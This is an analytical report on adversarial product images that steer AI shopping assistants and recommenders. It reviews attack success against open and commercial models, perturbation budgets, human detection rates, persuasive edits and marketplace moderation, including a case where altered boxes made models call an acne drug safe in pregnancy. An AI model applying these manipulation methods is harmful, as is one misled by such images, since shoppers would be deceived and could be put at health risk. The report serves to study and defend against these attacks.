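The study reports attack success rates of 53% to 67% against LLaVA-v1.5 and 7% to 16% against Qwen2.5-VL. These figures are 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they include mistakes the models would have made without an attack. Compared with clean photos, the attacks reduced correct purchases by 43 to 57 percentage points for LLaVA-v1.5 and by 5 to 14 points for Qwen2.5-VL.

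Even the corrected figures may overstate what a seller would gain, because they count every wrong purchase. In one example, the attacker had altered a photo of a sweatshirt and the user asked for trousers. The agent bought a golf bag, which earned the seller of the sweatshirt nothing. The study also has no random-noise control, so some of the wrong purchases could have happened simply because the photos were damaged.

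These attacks were far from reliable against Qwen2.5-VL at a budget of 16/255, but a better attack might have done more without making the changes more visible. Seip and Hein's attack won 81% to 94% of choices from the newer Qwen3-VL with half that budget, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the models and shops differ. A low success rate at one budget can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is poor, and only better attacks with the same budget could show which explanation is right.

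### Which claims the evidence supports

For the small changes that matter most here, attack success rises with the size of the change. The recommender attack improved with each increase up to 20/255, and the attack on Qwen3-VL became far more successful between 4/255 and 8/255. Du and colleagues found some evidence that gains may level off at larger sizes, but they varied penalties, and their least restricted attack probably failed for an unrelated reason.

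Attack results alone don't show whether most attacks succeed unnoticed, because that also depends on how people would judge the same photos. Suppose that 84% of photos altered at 8/255 mislead the model, roughly the average in Seip and Hein's shop. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people missed about 73% of the altered images at this budget. If that held for these photos too, between 57% and 73% of them would both mislead the model and escape notice, depending on how much the misleading photos and the missed photos overlap. But participants in the bird-photo survey missed fewer than 20% of the images at 8/255. At that rate, fewer than 20% of the photos could both mislead the model and escape notice.

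The claim that some attacks succeed inconspicuously has much better support. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL chose the altered product about 60% of the time when it reasoned first, three times the usual rate. People find changes of that size hard to see in some photos, though the bird-photo participants still caught more than half of them. Du and colleagues also found products that rose in the ranking after only minor changes. The most direct evidence comes from outside shopping. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues, who studied face recognition, had people judge the same images that had fooled the system. In the shopping studies above, researchers instead estimated what a person would notice from budgets, similarity scores or their own impressions.

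## Weak-to-strong tests against commercial models

Sellers can rarely inspect the model that will evaluate their photos, because ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on their owners' servers. They usually have to rely on transfer attacks, which tend to need larger changes than white-box attacks. In published tests on commercial assistants, the perturbation limits that worked ranged from 4/255 to 32/255, depending on the error the attacker wanted, which images the attacker paired and whether the photo contained text.

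### Why transfer attacks need larger changes

Suppose that raising colour value i by one unit changes the model's preference for the product by gᵢ. An attacker who can inspect the model knows whether each gᵢ is positive or negative, and can move every colour value by the full budget in the direction that helps:

$$\text{gain (white-box)} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

In a transfer attack, the directions come from a different model, so some of them are wrong. If a share p of them are right, and all colour values matter equally, the wrong ones cancel part of the gain:

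$$\text{gain (transfer)} = (2p - 1)\,\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

When 75% of the directions are right, the gain is half as large, and the attacker needs to make changes twice as large to compensate. When only 60% are right, the gain is a fifth as large, so an attack that works at 4/255 with full access would need 20/255 without it. Random noise gets half the directions right and gains nothing. Real models respond less simply than this, especially to large changes, but the calculation shows why a small disagreement between two models can substantially weaken an attack.

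Attackers get more directions right by targeting features that several public models share. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* that VLMs share a weakness because their image encoders have similar designs and training data. But an attacker who ignores each network's quirks has fewer ways to influence any single model, and so has to change the shared features more strongly. Zhang and colleagues write that strong transfer between models "appears to inherently require higher-magnitude patterns".

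### The same budget with less access

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* also tested PriceBlind, again at 8/255, on 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how often each model picked the expensive product on the same 200 shop screens.

| Change to the shop page | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Visible "Best Deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
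| Visible pop-up | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| PriceBlind, built on one public model | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| PriceBlind, built on two public models | 41% | 39% | 35% |

With two public models, the attack succeeded about half as often as it did on open agents, where its success rate was roughly 80%. With only one, it did worse than the visible label. Adding more public models raised the success rate on GPT-4o only slightly, to 45%, which suggests that two were enough to find most of the shared features.

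These rates may not hold in a real shop. The attacker again knew the page layout, and each model made a single choice from one screenshot, whereas a full agent would take further steps and might notice its mistake. The commercial models were also about two years old when the study appeared in April 2026.

An earlier comparison, from June 2024, also found a large drop. Wu and colleagues attacked web agents built on GPT-4V, using a budget of 16/256. They reached their 75% success rate on an agent whose images were described by a separate public model that the attacker could inspect. When they removed that model and used a transfer attack, success fell to 21%. It was 43% when GPT-4V wrote its own image descriptions. Part of the drop reflects a weaker agent, because without the descriptions it got only 65% of the steps in ordinary tasks right, down from 89%.

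Transfer attacks have since improved. In October 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that changes within 8/255 altered what GPT-4o recognized in 65.8% of their tests, for example from an apple to an orange. The rate for GPT-4.1 was above 50%. These figures measure changes in recognition, not purchases, so they aren't comparable with those for PriceBlind.

### Faces at three budgets

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a strength sweep on commercial models, using faces instead of products. They took photos of ten public figures and altered each one to match each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. They asked four models who was in the picture. They left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 because those models refuse to identify people.

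At 4/255, the four models almost never named the celebrity the attackers intended. At 8/255, Grok 4.2 named the intended celebrity for 54% of the images, Qwen 3.6 Plus for 49%, Llama 4 Maverick for 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 22%. Success was much higher still at 16/255. The study reports the 4/255 and 16/255 results only in a chart. A model would hardly ever name the intended celebrity by accident, so nearly all of this rise is due to the attack.

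Hiding a person's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. At 8/255, the models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of the images. Replacement worked better between people of the same gender. It worked worst when the researchers altered a man's photo to resemble a woman, with an average success rate of 23%. The test included only ten people, so differences in pose or lighting could explain part of this pattern.

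### Product cases from 4/255 to 32/255

For products, Zhang and colleagues tested single examples, each at only one budget, on models from early 2026. The table also includes two medicine boxes, but the question for those was about safety in pregnancy, not what to buy.

| Altered photo | Made to resemble | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 11 ($400) | Toy candy watch | 4/255 | Most of six models switched to a $280 Samsung watch |
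| Entry-level watch ($50) | Rolex Submariner | 8/255 | All models tested preferred it to a $440 Casio |
| Candy watch on an Amazon results page | Apple Watch | 8/255 | ChatGPT Atlas recommended it |
| Worn-out shoes | Nike Air Jordans | 16/255 | Grok preferred them to a new pair |
| Box of Roaccutane, an acne drug | Natalben, a prenatal supplement | 32/255 | All models tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro called it safe in pregnancy |
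| Box of Tylenol, a painkiller | Roaccutane | 32/255 | Grok 4.2 called it unsafe in pregnancy |

According to the study's text, most models changed their recommendation in the Apple Watch test, but according to a figure caption, all of them did. A strength of 4/255 was enough here, though it almost never worked on faces, probably because the Apple Watch task was easier. The face attack had to make a model give one particular name out of all the famous people it could identify, while the Apple Watch attack only had to make one of two products look less attractive. That is closer to hiding a face than to replacing it, and hiding was also the easier task at 8/255.

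This result is less useful to a seller than the others, because sellers can't normally replace the photo on a competitor's listing. It is evidence that a commercial model can respond to a very small change, but weaker evidence that this kind of sabotage is likely.

The choice of images also matters. A cheap watch already has a dial, hands and strap like a Rolex's, so the attack has less to add. Zhang and colleagues expect that better-matched images would also make the changes harder to see. But similarity doesn't explain every case, since the researchers used 16/255 for the worn-out shoes and the Air Jordans even though both were shoes. Each budget in the table is one that worked, and a smaller one might have worked too, including for the shoes.

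Text on a product makes an attack harder because the models read it, and the perturbation has to overcome strong evidence such as "Tylenol" printed on the box. Zhang and colleagues attribute the budget of 32/255 to this. Even at that budget, models often mentioned the original text in their answers. People can usually see changes of that size, so sellers of products that usually carry large print, such as medicines, cosmetics and packaged food, may find it hard to deceive an assistant without visibly damaging the photo.

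Text outside the photo could also protect shoppers. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, including the text, but failed again when the question directed the model to the article's text. On a marketplace, the seller controls the pixels of the photo, but the page displays the title and price. An assistant that reads "entry-level watch, $50" beside the picture has a reason to doubt that it is a Rolex. The watch comparison apparently gave the models only the two photos. In the Amazon test, the researchers swapped one product's image on a page of smartwatches, so the text around the candy watch presumably supported the deception.

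The four shopping cases are too few to give a success rate, and Zhang and colleagues chose the images by hand. They say they chose them to illustrate a range of outcomes, not only successes. They report rates over many images for faces and some other tasks, but not for products. The cases show that such photos can fool current assistants at 4/255 or 8/255, but not how often a typical seller would succeed. The researchers used a basic attack and did nothing to hide the changes beyond limiting their size, so a more refined attack might work with smaller changes.

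### Newer models at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255

Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests on more recent models. In the October 2026 version of their study, they tested M-Attack and their improved M-Attack-V2 on 100 pairs of general photos. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether a model's description of the altered photo matched the other photo in the pair. Each cell gives the success rate of M-Attack, followed by that of M-Attack-V2.

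| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% / 13% | 23% / 44% | 40% / 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% / 20% | 18% / 51% | 40% / 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6% / 19% | 12% / 49% | 24% / 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% / 20% | 47% / 69% | 88% / 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24% / 57% | 75% / 98% | 95% / 100% |

Both attacks succeeded more often on all five models as the budget increased. For M-Attack-V2, most of the rise came between 4/255 and 8/255, except on GPT-6 Astra, where the two steps were about equally large. At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 misled Grok 4.7 on more than half of the images and each of the other models on at most a fifth.

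The pattern of the changes mattered far more than their size, as in the white-box tests. An older attack called AttackVLM changed the images by nearly the same amount at 16/255, measured by average and squared distance, but succeeded at most 3% of the time, so damage to the photos can't explain these results.

A better method can also make up for a smaller budget. M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 did better than M-Attack at 16/255 on four of the five models, all but Gemini 3.8 Flash. A finding that one attack needs 16/255 may therefore not hold for later attacks.

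The exact percentages are less certain than the trend. In another run at 16/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-6 Luna instead of 58%, and 60% on GPT-6 Astra instead of 68%. A larger test with 1,000 pairs gave 61% on Luna and 53% on Astra. Results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are available only at 16/255, where M-Attack succeeded 85% of the time and M-Attack-V2 97%.

Newer models are not always harder to mislead. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on nearly all images with GPT-5, a 2025 model, so the GPT-6 models are clearly more resistant. But attack success on Claude models rose from 67% with Claude 3.7 to 97% with Sonnet 5.5. The researchers used a different model to judge the older results, so the comparison is rough, but a 30-point gap is probably too large for that to explain.

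JPEG compression did little to weaken M-Attack-V2 in tests on older models. At a budget of 16/255, saving the images at quality 75 left the attack's success rate almost unchanged on GPT-4o (99% to 97%) and Claude 3.7 (67% to 68%), and lowered it from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. The same compression made Seip and Hein's attack at 8/255 almost completely ineffective when that attack was not designed to account for it. The larger budget may have helped M-Attack-V2 withstand compression, but the two attacks also build their patterns differently.

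In all these tests, the models described general photos, not product listings. A seller's task could be easier, because a cheap watch looks more like a Rolex than one unrelated photo looks like another. But it could also be harder, because a shopping assistant may weigh the price, title and reviews as well as the image.

### When larger changes failed

In a test on a real shopping service, the smallest image changes worked best. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, attacked SnapShop, JD.com's image search, which takes a shopper's photo and returns the 50 most similar products. They wanted to put the first five products in an order they chose while keeping all five in the results. They could not inspect the model, but they could repeatedly submit altered photos and see how the results changed, so this was not a transfer attack.

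The tests covered five perturbation budgets, with 50 attacks at each. At 1/255, the top product seldom moved and the others shifted slightly. At 2/255, nearly all the chosen products stayed in the results, but their order changed considerably. At 4/255, usually only one to three of the five remained, and at 16/255 almost none did. The larger changes moved the photo's embedding so far that the search returned different products altogether.

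Changes of 1/255 gave the researchers only limited control over the order of products. When they tried to rearrange the first ten products using 100 queries per photo, about 59% of pairs ended up in the intended order, where 50% would mean no effect. With 25 products, 52% did. Microsoft's Bing image search was less sensitive to changes of 1/255, so they used 8/255 and put 73% of pairs in the intended order for five products and 58% for ten.

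The result is mainly of historical interest, because the service may have changed since 2021 and the altered image was the shopper's own search photo. To exploit it, a seller would have to get shoppers to search with a doctored picture. But it does show that an attacker who can't inspect a model doesn't always need large changes. Reordering five similar products takes a much smaller change than making a cheap watch look like a Rolex, and an attacker who can see the results after each attempt needn't rely on features that other models share.

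### The chance of succeeding unnoticed

If misleading the model and escaping notice are independent, meaning that people are equally likely to notice images that work and images that fail, the chance of both is a simple product:

$$P(\text{succeeds and goes unnoticed}) = s \times (1 - h)$$

Here s is the attack success rate and h is the hit rate, which for M-Attack-V2 was 27.4% at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. For GPT-6 Astra, this gives:

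$$8/255: \quad 0.44 \times (1 - 0.274) \approx 0.32$$

$$16/255: \quad 0.68 \times (1 - 0.42) \approx 0.39$$

Repeating the calculation for the other models gives the following estimates.

| Model | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% | 55% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71% | 58% |

Doubling the budget makes little difference for most models, because the gain in success and the loss from detection roughly cancel out. Success varied so much between runs that gaps of a few points are not meaningful. The difference is clear only for Grok 4.7, where the attack already succeeded 98% of the time at 8/255, so the larger budget mostly made the images easier to notice.

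Whether an image misleads the model and whether people notice it may well not be independent, because the target shapes that Zhao and colleagues saw in their successful images could also make the changes easier to notice. If, at 16/255, people noticed 50% of the images that mislead GPT-6 Astra but only 25% of those that don't, the overall hit rate would still be 42%, but the chance of succeeding unnoticed would be 34% instead of the 39% expected under independence.

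The error could also go the other way. When two products look alike, the added features may follow outlines already in the photo, which could make the attack more effective and harder to see. Without any assumption about how success and detection are related, the published rates are consistent with 26% to 58% for GPT-6 Astra at 16/255 and 17% to 44% at 8/255. For Grok 4.7, the relationship hardly matters because nearly every image succeeds. The figure must be between 71% and 73% at 8/255 and exactly 58% at 16/255.

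The estimates also depend on whose hit rate is used. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra at 8/255 would drop from 32% to below 9% with the bird-photo survey's hit rate of more than 80%. It would rise towards the 44% success rate with the lower hit rate expected of ordinary shoppers.

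## Product images with visible changes that look ordinary

A seller who photographs a watch on a marble table instead of a white sheet has changed most of the picture. Anyone can see the table, but nobody has a reason to report the photo, because sellers often photograph watches on tables. Most detection experiments test whether people can see an alteration. A seller cares more about whether the photo looks suspicious, and an obvious change can look innocent.

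*SteeringFrames* (2026) tested how suspicious people find picture frames that are added around photos and optimised to steer a VLM. The researchers showed 15 volunteers two images at a time and asked which looked more suspicious. When one image had an optimised frame and the other came from an earlier attack, the volunteers picked the earlier attack 94% of the time. When an optimised frame appeared beside the same frame before optimisation, they picked the optimised one slightly more than half the time, so it may still look a little odd. The study was small, and the earlier attacks had nothing to do with shopping. One of them shows written instructions as an image, which is easy to find suspicious.

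### How the usual measures score ordinary edits

A photo that is half knitwear and half white background could be changed in these three ways. The first adds noise of ±8. The second makes the light warmer by lowering every green value by 8 and every blue value by 24. The third replaces only the white background with a brown wooden table that has a visible grain.

| Change | Largest change to a colour value | PSNR | SSIM (greyscale) |
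|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8/255 | 31 dB | 0.88 |
| Warmer light | 24/255 | 25 dB | above 0.99 |
| Wooden table | over 150/255 | under 10 dB | about 0.56 |

The table gets the worst score on every measure, yet it is probably the least suspicious of the three. PSNR and SSIM give conflicting results for the warmer light, because a uniform colour shift changes every pixel but hardly affects the greyscale pattern. All these measures compare a photo with its original, whereas a moderator can only compare it with what sellers normally upload.

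### Colour and texture attacks in 2019

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, built two attacks that fool image classifiers without limiting how much a pixel may change. The first recoloured photos using a network trained to colour black-and-white pictures naturally. It mostly preserved predictable colours, such as the grey of a road, and changed objects that come in many colours, such as umbrellas. The second added texture from a similar photo of the object the attacker wanted the classifier to report. Both succeeded at least 98% of the time on the networks they were built for.

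The researchers then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk an altered photo and its original for three seconds and asked which was realistic. Workers picked the altered photo 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack, only slightly better than guessing, which would give 50%. Bhattad and colleagues call these figures averages, but each is the highest of four settings in their results table. The lowest were 42.7% for colour and 40.6% for texture.

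Two conventional attacks with small pixel changes scored 50.6% and 49.7%, so the large edits were not harder to spot. However, the large edits survived processing better. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the conventional attacks still worked on about 12% of images, the texture attack on 31% to 36% and the colour attack on 38% to 52%. The colour setting that survived compression best also looked least real, so attackers had to trade strength against appearance even without a perturbation budget.

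### TRAP and the image generator

*TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that choose between pictures. The attack moves a photo's embedding towards that of a phrase such as "premium quality", and an image generator then draws a new picture from the result. Penalties keep the new picture close to the old one. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's weights, but does test candidate pictures on the model.

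The study reports a 100% success rate on three open VLMs, compared with at most 36% for the other methods tested. The researchers took 100 general photos with captions and generated a deliberately unappealing version of each. They then altered this version and had the model choose between it and three competing pictures 100 times, in shuffled order. An attack succeeded if the model chose the altered picture more than 25% of the time, which is an even share among four. A 100% success rate means that all 100 pictures passed this threshold, but a model could still have chosen a competitor in most trials.

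The threshold is also easy to pass by luck. A picture with exactly a 25% chance of being chosen would pass in nearly half of tests, and the attack can run for up to 20 rounds, stopping when a picture reaches the threshold. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, since a chart in the study shows that success stays high as the threshold rises. The unappealing starting pictures are a more serious problem for a seller, who would normally begin with a decent photo. Only 14% to 21% of the starting pictures passed the threshold, and the study doesn't show that the altered pictures would beat the original photos.

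Seip and Hein later tried TRAP on ordinary product photos in their mock shop. Agents chose products with altered photos 17.6% of the time on average, and those with unaltered photos 20.7% of the time. The altered photos did worse in all 12 combinations of model and instruction type. Both studies' results could hold if TRAP improves a poor picture but not a good one. The shop was also a harder test, because the altered photo filled only a small part of the screen.

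Kang and colleagues call TRAP's changes "human-imperceptible", but they report no ratings by people. Seip and Hein write that the images "appear often unnatural", which is also an impression rather than a measurement. So there is little evidence that TRAP's images look ordinary. Kang and colleagues test only open models in their paper, although their conference slides list three more models, including GPT-4o.

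### Which ordinary edits sway models

Cherep and colleagues used edits that anyone could see. They gave an image-editing model 100 product photos and told it to make each one more appealing without changing the product. In a second version, a VLM judged the results and its feedback guided further edits over several rounds. Nine VLMs then chose between photos of different products in the same category. The researchers asked each question twice, with the order of the photos swapped, and set inconsistent answers aside. They ran similar tests with hotels, houses and job candidates.

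Across the four tasks, a single edit raised an image's chance of being chosen by about 20 to 40 percentage points, and more rounds of editing usually raised it further. With the researchers' own method, GPT-5.2 chose the original images 33% of the time and the final versions 67% of the time. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 22% and 73%.

The final edits to product images often moved the item from a plain background into a kitchen, garden or furnished room. They also added props such as plants, laptops or cookware, warm evening light, and hands or people using the product. Some showed a wallet open, with cash and cards inside. A language model compiled these themes from descriptions of the edited images, so they don't measure how much each change mattered.

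A seller may not need the list of themes, since a simple editing instruction worked nearly as well. When the researchers applied the themes for each product category to new photos, the models chose the edited versions 59% of the time, compared with 56% for photos edited with the simple instruction and 36% for the originals. The difference between 59% and 56% could be due to chance. People responded similarly, choosing original photos 35% to 42% of the time and photos with one simple edit 52% to 59% of the time.

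Much cruder changes can also work. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) tests whether VLMs can stand in for human consumers. It found that a yellow frame around one product on a pictured shelf multiplied that product's share of the models' choices by 4.4 to 5.8. A product usually chosen 5% of the time would be chosen 22% to 29% of the time with the frame. The frame is obvious, but a shopper might take it for a promotion.

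Cherep and colleagues checked whether their edits had preserved the items by asking people to match originals with final versions. Two people judged each of 400 pairs, and both were wrong on only 11. Ten of these showed job candidates, and the other showed a frying pan that closely resembled another in the set. The test shows that people could recognise the products, but not that every detail was accurate. One of the three editing methods sometimes added logos or promotional text, or changed a product's material.

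The researchers also tried to cancel the effect by having a model even out the lighting, backgrounds and other irrelevant features of the two photos before the choice. After three passes, people's preference for the optimised product photos fell from 66% to 50%, the level expected by chance. The VLMs' preference shrank but did not disappear, and their answers depended more on the order of the photos. The process also altered the original photos, so a marketplace that used it would change honest sellers' pictures too.

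### Editing a whole listing

*C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) targets recommenders that combine text and images by editing both a listing's words and its photo. It deletes some words and moves the words that best match the photo to the front. It then crops the photo, slightly adjusts its brightness and contrast, or leaves it unchanged. It plans these edits with public encoders and never queries the recommender.

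The researchers measured how many users saw the item among their top 20 recommendations. They tested only items that were in no user's top 20 before the attack. The results below are for two types of prompt on a recommender called VIP5.

| Dataset | Items tested | C3H | Best of 15 other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 9 | 27%, 27% | 20%, 19% |
| Beauty products | 14 | 2.9%, 6.2% | 1.7%, 3.5% |
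| Sports products | 6 | 2.8%, 10.6% | 2.1%, 9.6% |

The rise from zero makes the attack look stronger than it is. VIP5 ranked about 100 candidates for each user, so a random order would put any item in the top 20 for about 20% of users. C3H did somewhat better than a random order would for the videos and much worse for the products. All 15 other attacks reached at least 15% for the videos, which suggests that many kinds of change can lift an item that started at zero. C3H's lead over the best of these attacks is a fairer measure of what its design adds.

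In the better of the two settings, edited beauty listings reached 3.6% of users with only the photo changed, 1.5% with only the text changed, and 6.2% with both changed. The text mattered slightly more for the videos, which have longer captions. The same edited listings also reached 5% to 19% of users on Qwen2-VL, a different model.

Three automatic filters designed to catch unusual content changed the videos' exposure rate by less than half a percentage point. Guan and colleagues explain that the edited listings still resemble normal ones, so such filters have little to detect. They judged stealth with software scores, mainly the overlap between the old and new wording, and did not ask people. Crops and brighter lighting are routine, but a title with words deleted and reordered could read strangely, so a shopper might suspect the text before the photo. The researchers did not test the attack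 on a live marketplace.

### Where styling becomes manipulation

Sellers have always tried to make products look good, so a marketplace can't ban every photo that influences a choice. It could draw the line at the seller's intent. Noise at 8/255 only influences a model, so a seller who adds it deliberately can hardly call it styling. Warm light is harder to judge, because the same picture could come from a skilled photographer or from a program that tried dozens of versions on a ranker. Cherep and colleagues describe their edits as "typically without deceptive intent", although their software kept the versions that a VLM preferred. A moderator who sees only the finished photo can't tell how the seller made it. Intent is therefore less useful for screening uploads than for deciding on a penalty once an investigation has found the seller's tools or messages.

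A marketplace could instead judge a listing by whether it deceives the buyer. In a clear case from *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), researchers added fake bestseller badges to the photo of a Diet Pepsi pack to influence a shopping agent. The badges would be dishonest even if no software read them, as would an edit that makes plastic look like leather. C3H adds no words to a listing, but it marks negative words for deletion, and a listing can mislead by leaving out a drawback. This standard is practical because a moderator can check a claim against the product or the sales records.

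However, a rule against deception that covered only what the buyer sees would allow the altered photo of the $50 watch, because the photo misleads the buyer only through the assistant's advice. The rule would also have to cover advice that a seller has corrupted.

Judging an image by its effect on the model covers both hidden noise and visible edits, and doesn't require guessing at motives. A marketplace could replace the photo with a plain one and see whether the model's choice changes. But a good photograph would often fail this test, since people also prefer well-presented products. It would be fairer to compare the effect on models with the effect on people. That comparison would flag noise that sways only the model, but not a pleasant kitchen background that sways both.

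Even this comparison would flag some honest sellers. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) found that VLMs only partly reproduce people's judgements of which images are persuasive. The models often judged an image persuasive just because it contained persuasive cues. An honest seller's ordinary photo could therefore sway a model more than it sways shoppers.

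The best reason to remove a photo is that it deceives the buyer, either directly or through the assistant. A large effect on the model is a good reason to look at the listing more closely. If the photo accurately shows the watch in flattering light, the developer should fix the model and the seller should be able to keep the photo.

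## Whether a marketplace's reviewers would catch the images

A marketplace can still reject a photo at upload or remove it later, even if the photo fools both shoppers and their assistants. These checks matter because outside sellers account for about two-thirds of orders on Amazon, according to the company's EU risk assessment (Amazon, 2025). Amazon has described its checks in some detail, but other marketplaces may work differently.

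### How Amazon checks listing photos

Software has to do most of the checking, because people can examine only a tiny share of uploads. Amazon says in its *EU Store Transparency Report* (2024) that it scans billions of attempted changes to product pages every day, and that in 2023 it had more than 15,000 people working against counterfeits, fraud and other abuse. If all 15,000 did nothing but review changes, and there were only one billion a day, each person would have about 67,000 to check, or more than two per second over an eight-hour shift. For offensive products, for example, software flags suspicious listings and moderators then review those by hand.

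In the second half of 2023, Amazon took 280 million actions on its own initiative in its EU store, such as removing or disabling content. It counts 33 million of these, or 12%, as fully automated. A person did not necessarily look at a photo in the other 88%, because Amazon uses both software and investigators to decide what to do about suspicious content.

Much of the screening concerns brands. According to Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026), software scans text, logos and images for possible trademark and copyright violations before a listing goes live. Newer models consider text, pictures and prices together to catch counterfeits whose sellers have disguised a logo or an image. Of the checks described, this is the most relevant to adversarial images, because those sellers also alter pictures to mislead software.

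An altered photo might set off the brand check by accident. If the scanner uses an encoder like those the attack targets, it could classify a $50 watch as a Rolex and flag the listing as a possible counterfeit. But a reviewer who opened the listing would see an ordinary watch with no Rolex logo, and might well dismiss the warning as a mistake.

Other rules concern presentation. In *Listings Lounge*, a staff post on Amazon's seller forum, Manny_Amazon tells sellers that images must be clear, without pixelation or jagged edges. In *Product Image Requirements and Best Practices*, TaylorR_Amazon asks for a well-lit, in-focus main image. A strong perturbation might break these rules, but a faint one probably wouldn't. One seller replied to the first post that a "bot" suppresses the shop's gift-basket photos at every update, which the seller attributed to writing on the packaging. The complaint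 suggests that software enforces some image rules and sometimes makes mistakes, though a single complaint can't show how often.

When a photo breaks the rules, Amazon may remove it, edit it (for example, to take out a watermark) or hide the listing from search until the seller provides a better photo. If several sellers offer the same product, Amazon chooses among their images, so an attacker has the most control over the images of a product that nobody else sells.

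Some checks happen after the listing is live. Customers can report a problem from any product page, and cameras in Amazon's North American warehouses compare products with their catalogue images to find damage. The warehouse check would catch a seller who listed a real Rolex and shipped a cheap watch, but it would probably pass the adversarial listing, because that photo shows the watch that was shipped.

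### What outsiders can't see

Amazon says it uses image checks to find infringement, prohibited or unsafe goods, damage and poor presentation, but it does not mention checking for hidden patterns that sway a model. It may have such a check and not disclose it, since publicity would help attackers. There is also no public information on how many listing photos people review, how long they spend on each, whether they zoom in, or how many altered images they would catch.

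Even sellers don't know all the reasons for rejection. Amazon warns on its help page that it may not yet indicate every reason for passing over an image. News_Amazon promised sellers notifications about "previously unannounced image issues" in *Get more details on image issues with Compliance Issue report updates*.

KPMG's *Independent practitioner's assurance report* (2025) examined a random sample of the explanations Amazon gave for restricting content in the first half of 2025. More than 5% of them lacked the required information about the use of automation.

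Amazon's published success rates also don't show whether reviewers would catch the images. The company says it blocked more than 99.9% of suspected infringing listings before a brand owner had to find and report them. That figure covers only suspected listings, so it would exclude any whose adversarial photos succeeded in avoiding suspicion.

Researchers may be able to learn more from company data. According to Amazon's *Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, named after the EU law on online platforms, they can apply to a national regulator for "vetted researcher" status, which gives them access to it.

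### No confirmed case on a live marketplace

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a seller has used an adversarial photo on a live marketplace. The shopping studies used mock shops, screenshots or photos sent directly to an assistant. Zhang and colleagues swapped the picture in a screenshot of Amazon search results, and they say attacks "in the wild" may start to appear. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* states that no adversarial images were uploaded to public shopping sites. The 2021 attack on JD.com's image search reached a live service, but the researchers altered their own search photo, not a seller's listing.

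The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that sellers don't use the technique. Sellers have good reason to keep it secret, and customers who receive the product shown have little reason to complain about the photo. But the technique could also be rare, because better staging and fake bestseller badges need less expertise, and few people yet let software choose and buy products for them. The number of adversarial photos on marketplaces is unknown and could be zero.

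### Looking for something rare

If adversarial product photos are rare, reviewers face a much harder task than the people in the detection experiments, who were looking for alterations and saw many of them. A reviewer checks for counterfeit logos and bad backgrounds, and could work for years without seeing an adversarial photo.

People often miss targets that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

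Wolfe and colleagues traced the extra misses to a stricter cut-off for reporting a target, not to a fall in sensitivity (d′), in a 2007 follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Several attempts to correct the cut-off failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a less strict one when targets became rare again. A marketplace could copy this by regularly giving reviewers a batch of known altered images and telling them which ones they missed. Otherwise, reviewers would get almost no feedback, because a missed adversarial photo rarely leads to a complaint.

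If reviewers were as sensitive as the participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were at 16/255, but flagged only one clean photo in a thousand, they would catch about 11% of altered photos instead of 42%. Even that assumes they were looking for alterations.

### A hundred altered photos in a million

Suppose that a marketplace receives a million photos, that 100 of them are altered, and that reviewers look at every one. If they catch 42% of the altered photos and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones, they flag 42 altered photos and 99,990 clean ones:

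$$\text{altered share of flagged photos} = \frac{0.42 \times 100}{0.42 \times 100 + 0.10 \times 999{,}900} \approx 0.04\%$$

The table repeats the calculation with lower false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Altered photos flagged | Clean photos flagged | Flagged photos that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 99,990 | 1 in 2,382 |
| 2% | 42 | 19,998 | 1 in 477 |
| 1% | 42 | 9,999 | 1 in 239 |

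The middle row uses the rates from Zhao and colleagues' experiment. About 95% of the images that participants flagged there were altered, because half of all the images were. A reviewer with the same rates on this marketplace, where altered photos are much rarer, would be wrong about nearly every photo they flagged.

If an investigator spends 30 seconds on each flagged photo, reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% cuts the total from about 830 hours to 84. But reviewers still miss 58 of the 100 altered photos in every row. The last row is also optimistic, because reviewers who simply became more cautious would catch fewer altered photos, about 32 of the 100 at the sensitivity found in the experiment.

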